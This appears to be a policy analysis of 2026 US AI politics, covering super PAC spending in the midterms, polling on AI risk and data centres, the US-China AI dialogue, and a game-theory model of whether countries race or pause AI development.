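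Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, had spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it. But other legislators may have learned that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

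Defeating Bores also had a downside. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew from a planned $25 million donation after his employees protested. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

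### The November 2026 midterms

Both networks claimed success after the elections. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These results are weak evidence of voters' views, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats.

The group's preferred candidate lost in the competitive race where it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so AI may have had little to do with the result.

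Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters voted against AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican. Dislike of AI did not outweigh party loyalty, much as support for the nuclear freeze had not stopped people from voting for Reagan.

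China seems to have played a much smaller part in the campaign. NDTV Profit's account mentions data centres, cyberattacks, wealth inequality and the risk of human extinction, but not China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that falling behind China was an important concern but "not top of mind for most Americans". In the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

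Public anger about jobs and data centres is weak pressure for an international agreement, because politicians can respond with domestic laws instead of negotiating with Beijing. Losing an election over electricity bills would not give them a reason to sign a treaty on AI training. But voters who care little about beating China are unlikely to punish a leader for talking to it.

### The US-China AI dialogue

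Trump rejects a general slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But he was already holding talks with Beijing about it.

The first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. At the summit in Washington that followed, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

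The channel still needed a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). For the next round of talks, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, similarly called for a shared definition of a major risk, reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

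Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the November summit. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA reports that no written statement included this, so it is hard to say what either country has promised. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That week, the US government tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

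At the end of November, the two countries had a plan for an incident channel, a spoken understanding on military AI and another round of talks scheduled for the 27th. Neither had accepted inspections or any limit on how powerful its AI could become. Because the channel, the understanding and the talks don't slow either country down, k is irrelevant to them and the Senate has nothing to ratify, so Trump can agree to them regardless of what Americans think about beating China.

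Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If Chan is right about the leeway, signs of Chinese progress in AI could make American cooperation harder, because a president who fears being overtaken has more to lose by holding back.

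### Fear of AI and fear of cheating

The optimistic argument is that worry about AI widens the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. Someone who fears a disaster gains more from an agreement and should accept worse terms to get one. In the October poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and 73% prioritized safe development over staying ahead of the rest of the world (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

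*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument about governments. In its model, a country either races to build superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster, or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm a disaster does to both countries, on the same scale.

In a simplified version of the argument, the countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and a country that races while the other pauses wins nine times out of ten. Disaster is possible only if a racing country wins.

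- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5.
- A country that breaks the pause gets 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 2.
- If the other country is racing anyway, joining in is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C. Pausing is better only if C is above about 22.

When C is below 2, both countries race. When it is above 22, both pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if it doesn't, so the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues also describe a case with unequal countries, in which the leader pauses and the one behind races to catch up.

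The paper argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing opinion polls as part of the evidence. This is the weakest step, because the model depends on governments being worried, and a frightened public doesn't guarantee that. The 62% in the October poll was also roughly the same as in August 2025, despite a year of alarming incidents. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

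The pessimistic argument is that opponents would attack any agreement by saying China will cheat. This would do the most damage among people in the middle range of the model, who want to pause only if the other side does. Almost no Americans trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement, and the freeze polls show how far support can fall when people assume a rival is cheating.

How far the accusation would reduce support depends on whether voters only hear that China might cheat or come to believe it. In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, support for AI limits fell by 16 points after questions that raised the Chinese threat. A fall of that size would reduce the 73% in the September poll to 57%, still a majority. In the 1982 freeze poll, support fell by about 40 points when people had to assume that the Soviet Union would end up stronger. A similar fall would leave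 about a third of the public supporting an AI agreement.

The 2026 campaign suggests that talk of China alone doesn't make voters friendlier to the AI industry. But there was no actual agreement to campaign against. A real one would give opponents specific clauses to attack, and perhaps an intelligence report about a secret data centre to cite.

### The terms of a deal

Surveys give some guidance on which terms would survive such a campaign, though much of it comes from weapons and climate policy.

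| Term | What surveys suggest | Status for an AI deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual: China accepts the same limits | About 70% backed a two-sided nuclear freeze, and climate agreements gained support when more countries took part | Probably favoured, but no poll seems to have asked about a joint pause |
| Verified: inspectors check compliance | 74% backed a treaty on autonomous weapons with an enforcement agency, and few Americans trust Beijing's promises | Probably favoured, but nobody has varied the inspections |
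| Leaves the existing gap unchanged | The freeze was most popular when it left the two sides equal, and Americans dislike trade deals from which China gains more | Untested |
| Penalties if China cheats | People supported punishing countries that break climate treaties, and 64% want limits on sharing AI technology with adversaries | Favoured separately, untested together |
| A short trial period | About six in ten accepted a six-month nuclear freeze without the Soviet Union | Untested with China |
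| Humans decide on major military action | 57% of voters oppose letting AI choose the target of a strike | Favoured in principle |
| A channel for reporting incidents | No poll found | Untested, but it costs the public nothing |

The term that leaves the gap unchanged is the hardest to negotiate, because it has to appeal both to Beijing and to the many Americans who think China leads. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. Reagan objected to a nuclear freeze because he thought it would leave the United States in second place, and Xi could object to an AI freeze for the same reason.
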